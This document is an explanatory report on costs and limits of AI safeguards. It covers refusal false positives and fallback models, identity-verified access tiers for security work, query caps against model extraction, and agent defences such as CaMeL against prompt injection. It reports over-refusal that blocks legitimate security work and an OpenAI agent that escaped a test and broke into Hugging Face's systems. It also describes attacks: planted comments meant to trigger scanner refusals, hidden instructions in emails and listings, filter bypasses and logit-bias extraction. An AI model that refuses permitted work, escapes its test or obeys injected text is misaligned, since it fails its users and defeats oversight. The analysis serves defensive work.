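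The 95% figure is compatible with the complaints because it is an average over all users. Someone planning holidays may never trigger the filter, while a security analyst may trigger it all day. Difficult tasks may also trigger it more often. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. On this test, falling back to Opus 4.8 lowered the overall pass rate by less than one point, much less than blocking those tasks would have.

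Anthropic also tried acting on flags without telling users. Its explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, was that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic apologised for choosing the hidden version, called it the wrong trade-off and switched to visible fallbacks. It may have been right about false alarms, but users who aren't told that a safeguard has made their answer worse have no reason to try another tool.

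Refusals matter most during an attack. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* that Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work when Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the break-in. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. David Bianco of the security group Cisco Talos calls this a "safety penalty" and advises security teams to measure how often their AI tools refuse and to prepare an alternative.

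### Later adjustments

Anthropic first made the cybersecurity filter stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make the model identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both versions of the model until the government lifted them on 30 June.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the new classifier gave programmers more false alarms for very little extra security, though it presumably helped bring the model back into use.

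The later changes reduced blocking. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks, where a query goes to a weaker model, by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Professional research in fields such as virology still went to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally" respond to harmful content, but gives no figure for the attacks the classifier misses. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

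Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its coding tool around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also says that the safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Part of the reduction comes from a change of policy, since Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but still not to write code that exploits them.

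The false alarms may also have lost Anthropic some business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Setting off a filter on purpose

Attackers can also exploit false alarms. If a defender's tool processes text that an attacker wrote, the attacker can include something likely to trigger a refusal. The tool may then stop before it reaches the part that matters.

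The security company ESET found an attempt of this kind in 2026. *GuardBreaker* (2026), published on ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment that did nothing when the script ran. ESET believes the comment was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code, but does not claim that this worked. Other security companies have found similar material in software packages published for programmers to download.

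This is a form of prompt injection. It is easier than getting a harmful request through a filter, which requires keeping the score below the threshold while still getting useful help. Here the attacker only needs a high score, and a wide safety margin gives them more ways to get one.

The attacker's gain depends on what happens after the flag. If the operator's software treats a refusal as "nothing found", the malware gets through. If it holds the file as suspicious, the comment draws attention to the malware, and few harmless files would be held because they seldom contain such text. An attacker could still send many decoys to keep the analysts busy. Reviewing 1,000 of them at two minutes each would take about 33 hours.

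The operator could instead pass a refused file to another model with different safeguards, as Hugging Face's staff did by hand. People then don't have to handle routine cases, but the operator has to maintain a second model that is good enough for the job. A developer could also exempt security teams from the filter if it can verify who they are.

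## Limits on accounts, queries and answers

Besides verifying customers, the operator can redesign the service around a model by limiting how many queries each account may send, returning less information with each answer, and watching how customers use their accounts.

### Query limits

A cap on queries slows an attack down or forces the attacker to open more accounts. Suppose an attack needs N queries, each account may send c queries a day, and the attacker is willing to wait t days. The attacker then needs

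N / (c × t)

accounts, rounded up. The table applies a cap of 100 queries a day to attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Queries | Accounts needed to finish in a day | Accounts needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting phishing pages past a detector (winners of the 2021 competition) | 320 | 4 | 1 |
| Strongest adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5's calendar tool | 2,160 | 22 | 1 |
| The copying of Claude that Anthropic alleged | 16 million | 160,000 | 5,334 |

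A patient attacker could carry out either of the first two attacks from a single account. The cap makes copying harder, but Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts in that case, far more than the 5,334 in the table. An honest firm that processes 500 documents a day would reach the cap every morning.

Caps work better if accounts are hard to get. In a hypothetical case where a fake account costs $1, the 5,334 accounts would cost about $5,300. If identity checks raised the price to $50 per account, they would cost about $267,000. This increase shows why operators combine caps with identity checks, though it would matter little to an attacker who needs only one account.

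A narrower cap would affect fewer customers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a customer with ordinary query access could copy the final layer of several OpenAI models. The attack cost under $20 for two older models, and they estimated it would cost under $2,000 for a version of GPT-3.5. The final layer is a small part of a model, and they saw no immediate practical consequences, but they say nobody had extracted such precise information from a production language model before.

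The attack used *logit bias*, an option that lets developers make chosen tokens more or less likely in the answer. Carlini and colleagues considered capping the number of logit-bias queries per prompt. The cap could not depend on the model's size, because it would then reveal that size. The operator would also have to record every user's queries. To stop an attacker from splitting the work among several accounts, the operator would have to pool the records of all its customers, which creates a serious privacy risk.

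An operator can look for suspicious sequences of queries instead of counting them. One altered image may seem harmless, but 300 nearly identical images from the same account suggest that somebody is looking for a version that fools the classifier. Researchers have proposed such detectors for copying and evasion. Carlini and colleagues, who give no false positive rates, warn that attackers can often get past them.

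An attacker can also weaken these detectors by spreading queries over many accounts. If a detector flags an account after 50 related queries, the attacker could divide 320 queries among seven accounts and stay below the limit. Comparing queries across accounts would help, but it could also flag unrelated honest users who send similar queries, such as students working on the same exercise. A block could also reveal to a user that someone else had recently sent a similar query.

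OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI takes more of their activity into account in its monitoring, and the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. This spares most customers these restrictions, but OpenAI does not say how it rates accounts or how many honest users it rates as high-risk.

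### Less informative answers

A classifier can return a label alone, or a label with a confidence score. An attacker learns less from labels alone, because a small change to an input might lower the score from 97% to 95% without changing the label. As Brink and colleagues pointed out, most users don't need the scores, but some do. A bank that buys a fraud detector might want an analyst to check the payments that score between 40% and 70%, which it couldn't identify from labels alone.

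A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and many services returned these probabilities for the few most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues found that copying the final layer was about ten times cheaper when a query could both use logit bias and return probabilities. They suggested several defences, all with drawbacks.

| Change | Effect on the attack | What honest users lose |
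|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Any direct control over which tokens the model favours |
| Replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens | Prevents it | The ability to favour a token without forbidding others |
| Allow logit bias or probabilities, but not both in one query | Makes it about ten times more expensive | Probabilities that reflect the bias |
| Add noise to the model's scores | Prevents it with enough noise | Some of the model's usefulness |
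| Add another layer at the end of the model | Prevents it | Speed or money, because each answer needs more computing |

The last change is an integrated defence, and the others are operational.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* reported that since 3 March logit bias had still affected the text, but not the probabilities that the service returned. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user dated the same change to about 4 March 2024 and said that developers could now get the 20 most likely tokens instead of 5. These are users' observations, but the change they describe would have much the same effect as the measure in the third row of the table.

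The developers who lost most were using a language model as a classifier. They needed the probability of each label, such as "Arts" or "Sports" for a headline. One user had set a strong bias towards the label tokens, which made the service return probabilities only for those. After the change, the service gave a label's probability only if the label was among the 20 most likely tokens. That is probably enough for a classifier with four labels, but it can't be enough for one with 50.

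In a later thread, *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer asked for the missing function. Another user replied that OpenAI was trying to stop people from copying its models, which may be right but is not an official explanation. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a Google customer reported that token probabilities had stopped working for two preview models. The error message gave no reason except that the model did not support them, so the change may have nothing to do with security. None of these threads shows how many developers the changes affected.

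The protection is also modest. If a $20 attack becomes ten times more expensive, it still costs only $200, which would not deter a competitor. These changes do not prevent distillation either, because it needs only the answers themselves.

The reasoning that some models write before they answer may be the most useful text for distillation. An operator can hide this text or show only a summary, which leaves a competitor with less to train on, though the competitor can still copy the final answers. Honest users lose a way to check how the model reached its answer, and developers have less information for finding the mistake when a long task fails. The operator still has the full reasoning and can use it for monitoring.

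### Identity checks and graded access

Defenders and criminals may both ask a model for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. A filter cannot distinguish between them, but an operator that checks identities can consider who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI relax their safeguards for security workers they have verified.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers in early December 2026.

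| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
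| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Nobody has to apply for everyday work such as reviewing code or patching known flaws. For Defense Access, an individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must provide its registration details, confirm that its staff use multi-factor authentication, and replace its API keys (the codes that let its software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic also requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer accepts long-lived keys.

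Red Team Access requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and evidence of expertise, such as a recognised accreditation for a testing firm. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been in business for at least a year, have at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. The one-year minimum excludes newer firms even if their staff are skilled.

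The waiting times are targets, and Anthropic does not publish the actual waits. High demand has delayed Red Team reviews, and Specialized Access takes even longer because Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. The rule excludes most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated warnings. Only Bedrock customers with an exemption can join.

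Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs a second approval, which takes about a week, to work for clients. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including the laws of the country where it operates and the risk that someone could force it to share its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

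OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. Its Blue tier reduces refusals for defensive work. The Red tier covers penetration testing and exploit development, and includes models trained for cybersecurity. In November 2026, only organisations could apply for Red, although OpenAI had said in August that both tiers were available to approved individuals.

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update reports that the identity check includes a government ID and signals such as the condition of the person's device. The required security settings turn off password sign-in and ordinary email recovery, so someone who loses every key may lose the account permanently. Someone with a recovery key must still wait 48 hours.

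OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain the failure. OpenAI gives no target for review time, and approval does not exempt a customer from data retention. As with Anthropic's programme, customers cannot pass their access on to others. Neither company says what share of applicants it turns down.

### The restrictions on Astra

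OpenAI also sets different limits for different models. It rated Astra its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general release can review and patch code but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real.

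At first, only a handful of partners could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow, but in late November Blue customers still had the standard safeguards on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Red reduced refusals. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised.

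OpenAI has not published how often Astra refuses honest users, but it did compare the tiers on an earlier model. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced cybersecurity requests that each model completed in an internal test.

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
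| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The test used requests such as bypassing a login or developing a chain of exploits, so OpenAI intended most of the refusals in the first two rows. The figures do not measure how often ordinary defensive work is refused. The results show that an integrated defence can limit the effect of removing an operational one. OpenAI says that Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but removing them added only half a percentage point because the model itself still refused. OpenAI had to train another model to let approved testers do this work.

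In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer outside these programmes describes his experience of the checks. He says he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found one before a safeguard stopped the work. He objected to waiting several days, handing over his ID and giving up any exemption from data retention, all without a guarantee of approval. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, hosted in the EU.

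Some of his complaint does not match Anthropic's current rules. The target for Defense Access is two days, and some organisations can keep a data exemption. But Anthropic also says nobody needs to apply for everyday secure development, and his work sounds like that.

He also argues that criminals can use models that have no safeguards. This is a strong objection for a flaw that GLM 5.3 can find, because the identity check delays the defender and denies the attacker very little. It is weaker for a model like Astra, if OpenAI is right about what Astra can do. Restricting access therefore becomes less useful as the models that anyone can download catch up with the restricted one.

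### Monitoring and bans

OpenAI's classifiers check the Astra model's reasoning and actions while it works and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. If a customer's software is using the model through the API, the task stops.

OpenAI warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, but gives no false positive rate. A false alarm could stop an overnight task after ten minutes, and the customer might not find out until morning. Monitoring can also miss things, and Campus Technology reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions.

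A ban usually comes after the attacker has received some answers. It does little harm to an attacker with spare accounts, such as the resellers in Anthropic's copying case. A mistaken ban would do much more harm to an honest customer whose product depends on one account. Identity checks make bans more effective, because the attacker then needs a new identity as well as a new account.

Limits on accounts also make mistakes harder to correct. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not guarantee approval or say how many people were affected.

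### Random audits

An operator can also have people check a random sample of a model's decisions. Besides showing how common attacks are, this can expose an attacker who repeats a successful trick. If auditors check a share a of all decisions, and an attacker succeeds k times, the chance that at least one of those successes is in the sample is

1 − (1 − a)^k.

If auditors review a 1% sample, an attacker who succeeds once has a 1% chance of having that success reviewed, while one who succeeds 100 times has a 63% chance of having at least one reviewed. The auditors still have to recognise the attack.

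Audits are practical when decisions are few and valuable. If a lender makes 1,000 decisions a day and each check takes two minutes, checking 1% of them takes 20 minutes a day. For a chatbot with 10 million requests a day, checking 1% at the same speed would take more than 3,300 hours a day. If the audit happens afterwards, honest customers don't have to wait, but a stranger may read their data.

### Retraining

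Regularly retraining a model can help defend it, because an attack prepared against one version may fail against the next. Retraining is an integrated defence, but an operator can schedule it like any other maintenance.

The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much retraining helps. Attacks prepared on a separately trained copy caused a little over half as many extra errors as attacks prepared on the network itself. A retrained model might resemble its predecessor more closely than that copy resembled the network, and more of the old attacks would then still work.

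The attacker can also prepare a new attack. If this takes 320 queries, monthly retraining gives little protection unless a query limit slows the attacker. If the operator retrains on what customers submit, the attacker may be able to poison the new version too.

The cost depends on how the operator trains the model. Raff and colleagues say that an ordinary model can cost between $40 and $100,000 to train, and that making it robust can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing. That seems high for adversarial training on images, where the seven-step search multiplied the work by about eight. Even so, if ordinary training costs $1,000, retraining every month would cost $12,000 a year with ordinary training, $96,000 at eight times the cost, and $1.2 million at 100 times.

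Customers also have to adapt to each new version. A prompt that worked with the old model may give different answers with the new one, and a firm may have to retest its product. A provider can make this easier by keeping the old version available for a while, but attacks prepared against that version will then keep working too.

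## Restricting what an agent can do after reading hostile text

Limits on accounts do not stop prompt injection, because an attacker can hide an instruction in an email without having an account with the service that reads it. Training a model to ignore such instructions helps, but adaptive attacks still often succeed. Some developers therefore assume that hostile text will sometimes deceive the model, and they restrict what the agent can do afterwards. These restrictions are operational defences, because the software that runs the agent's tools enforces them.

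### One invoice, two agents

Suppose a user tells an agent to read their mail and pay the invoice. An undefended agent works in a loop. The model calls a tool to fetch the mail, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the messages to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation and chooses its next tool. If one message contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model reads it alongside the user's request and may follow it.

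CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the invoice, the steps would be:

1. The *privileged* model sees the user's request but none of the mail. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the Python programming language: fetch the mail, find the account number and the amount, make the payment.
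2. The interpreter runs the plan and fetches the messages.
3. The *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns the account number and the amount.
4. The interpreter stores both values with labels that record where they came from and who may read them.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's rules and allows or denies the call.

The instruction to forward the inbox now does nothing, because the plan has no forwarding step and the model that wrote the plan never receives the mail. But a hostile message can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, and only the rule in step 5 can stop a payment to that account. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of such a rule, which forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount came from untrusted text.

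| Situation | Undefended agent | CaMeL without the payment rule | CaMeL with the payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message tells the agent to forward the inbox | May forward it | Cannot forward it | Cannot forward it |
| A message substitutes the attacker's account number | May pay the attacker | May pay the attacker | Blocks the payment |
| The invoice is honest | Pays it | Pays it | Blocks the payment |

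The rule also blocks the legitimate invoice, because its account number came from an email too. The user would have to enter or confirm the details. An operator could instead take account numbers from a list of known suppliers, but the amount would still come from the email.

Labels also control where data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which only people who may read all of a value's sources may read the value itself. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Bob. Similarly, a summary that draws on one untrusted email is itself untrusted.

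CaMeL checks its rules as the plan runs, so a long task can fail at its last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before the agent uses any tool. It could reject the invoice plan before the agent fetches the mail and return the reason to the privileged model, which can then try another plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to check them, so it may also reject some safe plans.

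### Tasks that depend on what the text says

Fixing the plan in advance is awkward when the agent must read something to know what to do. Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, sorted the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo by whether they require this. The tasks are set in simulations of an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack.

| Kind of task | Example | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
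|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, with no need to read the text | Send the top three emails to a colleague | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Fixed steps, but a model must read the text | Summarise the top three emails and send the summary | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Steps that depend on the text | Create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

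The last row covers about 20 of the 97 tasks. Some of them are still possible with isolation. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' agent, can use a quarantined model to check whether any email requests a meeting, and shows the planning model only a yes or no. A hostile email can make that answer wrong, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction. If the planning model may choose among eight actions instead, the text can influence it by three bits. CaMeL's plans can also contain branches if the privileged model includes them beforehand.

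Open-ended requests are harder to secure. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in the list. An attacker who can edit the list can just add a task, and a rule strict enough to block that task also blocks the user's own. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES failed many banking tasks because the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

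AgentDojo may understate this problem. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, in which plans change during the task and third parties give the agent helpful instructions. An agent that commits to a plan before reading anything would probably lose more of its usefulness on AgentDyn.

### Cheaper defences on AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *AgentDojo*. One of its banking tasks is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to send as much of the user's money as possible to another account. They tested several simple defences with GPT-4o. Without any defence, the model completed 69.0% of the ordinary tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in about half of the attacks.

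In one defence, a detector screened the result of every tool call and stopped the agent if it found anything suspicious. This cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but false positives lowered benign utility to 41.5%, the drop Bhowmik cited. Repeating the user's request after every tool call raised benign utility to 85.5%, probably because the model was less likely to lose track of the request, but 27.8% of attacks still succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that this defence would withstand an adaptive attack.

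A third defence, the *tool filter*, had the model choose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted text. An agent asked to summarise email, for example, would keep the tool for reading mail but not the one for sending it. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. The filter works when the user's task only involves reading and the attacker needs to send something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The invoice is one such case, because the agent needs a payment tool to pay it.

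### What the rules block and isolation recovers

Costa and colleagues measured the effects of rules and isolation separately, also with GPT-4o. Their basic agent runs the ordinary agent loop, while FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context. The table shows each agent's benign utility with and without rules that block risky tool calls.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
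|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With rules, none succeeded against either, so the rules were enough to stop these attacks without isolation. Isolating the planning model from untrusted text let the agent complete more tasks under the rules. Once the basic agent has read an untrusted email, the rules treat everything it does next as untrusted, whereas FIDES can often finish the task without its planning model reading the email.

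GPT-4o's average over the four settings fell from 84% with the basic agent and no rules to 50% with FIDES and the rules. Costa and colleagues call the loss of utility modest, which is hard to accept for this model. Some of the failures were GPT-4o's own mistakes, such as confusing the names of stored values. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES without rules did only 6.3% worse than the basic agent. Better models should therefore lose less utility to isolation, but they won't help with the tasks that the rules are meant to block.

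The operator also has to write the rules and label the data. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A real operator doesn't know in advance which attacks will come, and would have to distrust more data or risk missing an attack.

### The time isolation takes

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with other defences in *AttriGuard*, a paper named after their own defence. When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard runs the model again on a version of the outside text with the commands rewritten as statements. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. If the model no longer proposes a similar call, AttriGuard treats the original call as caused by the text and blocks it.

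Like CaMeL, IPIGuard, another defence in the comparison, plans the order of tool calls before reading anything, but it lets the agent use read-only tools at any time. The table gives results on AgentDojo for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B. The attack success rates are averages over four fixed attacks, and the times come from runs under one of those attacks.

| Defence | Benign utility, Gemini | Benign utility, Llama | Attack success, Gemini | Attack success, Llama | Seconds per task, Gemini | Seconds per task, Llama |
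|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 59.8% | 16.9% | 15.5% | 11 | 14 |
| Detector | 32.6% | 38.0% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9 | 14 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 37.0% | 0% | 0% | 165 | 105 |
| IPIGuard | 73.9% | 57.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 103 | 52 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 54.4% | 0% | 0% | 32 | 41 |

He et al. describe CaMeL and IPIGuard as one to two orders of magnitude slower than the undefended agent, but in their measurements the defended agents took only about 4 to 14 times as long. The undefended Gemini agent also spent some of its time on the attackers' tasks, so the ratio could be larger when nobody is attacking. A wait of nearly three minutes hardly matters when the agent is paying an invoice in the background, but it would be tiresome for someone waiting for an answer.

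CaMeL stopped every attack but completed 20 to 23 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks than the undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, however, reports that CaMeL's task performance is comparable to an undefended agent's. The difference may come from the models used, and He and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method did better. With Gemini, the undefended agent often stopped to ask the user for the current time. IPIGuard's fixed order of tool calls made the agent continue, so its gain with Gemini has little to do with security.

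AttriGuard looks best in the table, but it offers no security guarantee because the agent still reads the hostile text. He and colleagues therefore ran adaptive attacks on 61 test cases, with up to 200 attempts at each. The attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 25% to 82% for the other defences they tested this way. They did not include CaMeL, so the results don't show whether AttriGuard is as secure as isolation. They also left out four user tasks, including those in which the user lets untrusted text decide what the agent does.

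### Small models and hundreds of attacks

CaMeL relies on a language model to write a program that runs. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which introduces its own defence, also tests how well small models do this. It covers 15 models with public weights, 13 of which have between 1.7 and 12 billion weights. With eight of the 15, more than 15% of CaMeL's programs failed to run. With the worst, Granite-4.2-8B, 68% failed.

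In CapLite, the model sees the user's request and commits to every action that will change something, such as a payment, before it reads any outside text. It does not write a program or any rules. Ordinary code then allows an action only if details such as the recipient and the amount exactly match values in the request. CapLite would allow "Pay 480 euros to this account" if the request included the account number, but it would ask the user to confirm "Pay the invoice".

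The comparison includes two more defences in which the model writes the restrictions. In Progent, it writes a policy on which tool calls to allow, and in DRIFT, the expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their details. The table shows averages over the 15 models on AgentDojo, except for successful attacks, which are totalled. An episode is one attempt at a task.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tokens per episode |
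|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, partly because it had the model try to repair failed programs up to ten times. CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent but completed less than half as many ordinary tasks. In 43% of CapLite's failures, the small model's plan was missing a necessary action.

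The more permissive defences completed more tasks, and each let hundreds of attacks through. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often attacks occur. Progent completed 15.7 percentage points more ordinary tasks than CapLite, and 4.85% of attacks succeeded against it. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, the number of extra tasks Progent completes for each attack it lets through is

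0.157 / (0.001 × 0.0485) ≈ 3,200.

CapLite is then the better choice only if the harm from one successful attack outweighs the benefit of 3,200 completed tasks. Emptying a bank account might do that much harm, but sending an unwanted Slack message would not. Adaptive attacks on Progent could lower the 3,200 figure.

These results are weak evidence of how CaMeL performs with the strongest models. With Gemma-4-12B, which rarely wrote a program that failed, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 63.4% for the undefended agent and 42.0% for CapLite. Better programs may not remove the whole loss, though, since He and colleagues found that CaMeL lost about 23 points of benign utility with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Both He and colleagues and Xu and colleagues were testing their own methods against rivals.

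All these defences control an agent's actions better than its answers. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with a hidden instruction that makes an agent always recommend that hotel. The quarantined model in CaMeL could pass on that recommendation without breaking any rule about tools. Xu and colleagues excluded attacks on the agent's final answer from their count of successful attacks, because CapLite does not defend against them.

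### Asking the user

When a rule blocks a legitimate payment, the agent can ask the user for permission instead of giving up, as He and colleagues suggest to make AttriGuard's false positives less disruptive. The user then faces a short delay rather than a failed task, but the request only protects them if they read it.

The figures from Costa and colleagues give a rough idea of how often an agent would interrupt the user if it asked permission instead of blocking actions. In the banking tasks, rules reduced the basic agent's benign utility by about 61 points, so it would have to ask in roughly six tasks out of ten. For FIDES the reduction was 12.5 points, or about one task in eight. FIDES also failed some tasks for other reasons, and might have needed permission for those if it had got further.

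Xu and colleagues counted each confirmation request as a failure, but these requests made up only 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures. Even if a user had answered them all and those tasks had then succeeded, benign utility would have risen from 28% to at most about 37%.

Costa and colleagues warn that approval prompts can cause "confirmation fatigue", in which people get used to approving requests, and that attackers can also talk users into approving them. Fatigue is a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack. The user will see a hostile request about once every 250 days. Reading each request for ten seconds takes almost seven minutes a day, while approving everything is the right decision 99.99% of the time. If the user reads only one request in five, at least 80% of the hostile ones will get through.

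The wording of a request probably matters too, because "Allow payment?" gives the user nothing to check. CaMeL records where each value came from, so its request could show that the account number came from an email and who sent it. The user could then compare the number with an earlier invoice or telephone the supplier. A careful user would still spend time checking every legitimate invoice, so it makes sense to save such requests for actions that are hard to undo.

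### Sandboxes

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact. It can reduce the number of permission requests by making many actions safe enough to allow without asking. For example, a programming agent might be free to edit and run anything in one project folder but have to ask before opening other files or contacting an unfamiliar website.

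A sandbox removes fewer permission requests when the agent's work often crosses its boundary. An agent that would otherwise ask before each of 100 commands asks only 10 times if 90 of them stay inside the sandbox. A project that often downloads software from new sites would benefit less. The operator could allow more sites, but each one gives a deceived agent another place to send data.

A sandbox works poorly for the invoice task because the agent needs access to both the mailbox and the bank. The sandbox can allow or block a connection to the bank, but a connection that lets the agent pay the supplier also lets it pay an attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about email. If a sandbox lets the agent send messages, a hidden instruction can still make it send private data in an ordinary-looking message.

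*Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends using CaMeL's checks together with a sandbox. CaMeL can block a message because of where its contents came from, even if the agent is generally allowed to send mail. The sandbox is more useful when an approved tool runs unfamiliar code, because CaMeL's rules apply when the agent calls the tool, but only the sandbox limits which files the code can then open.

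## Built-in and added defences compared and combined

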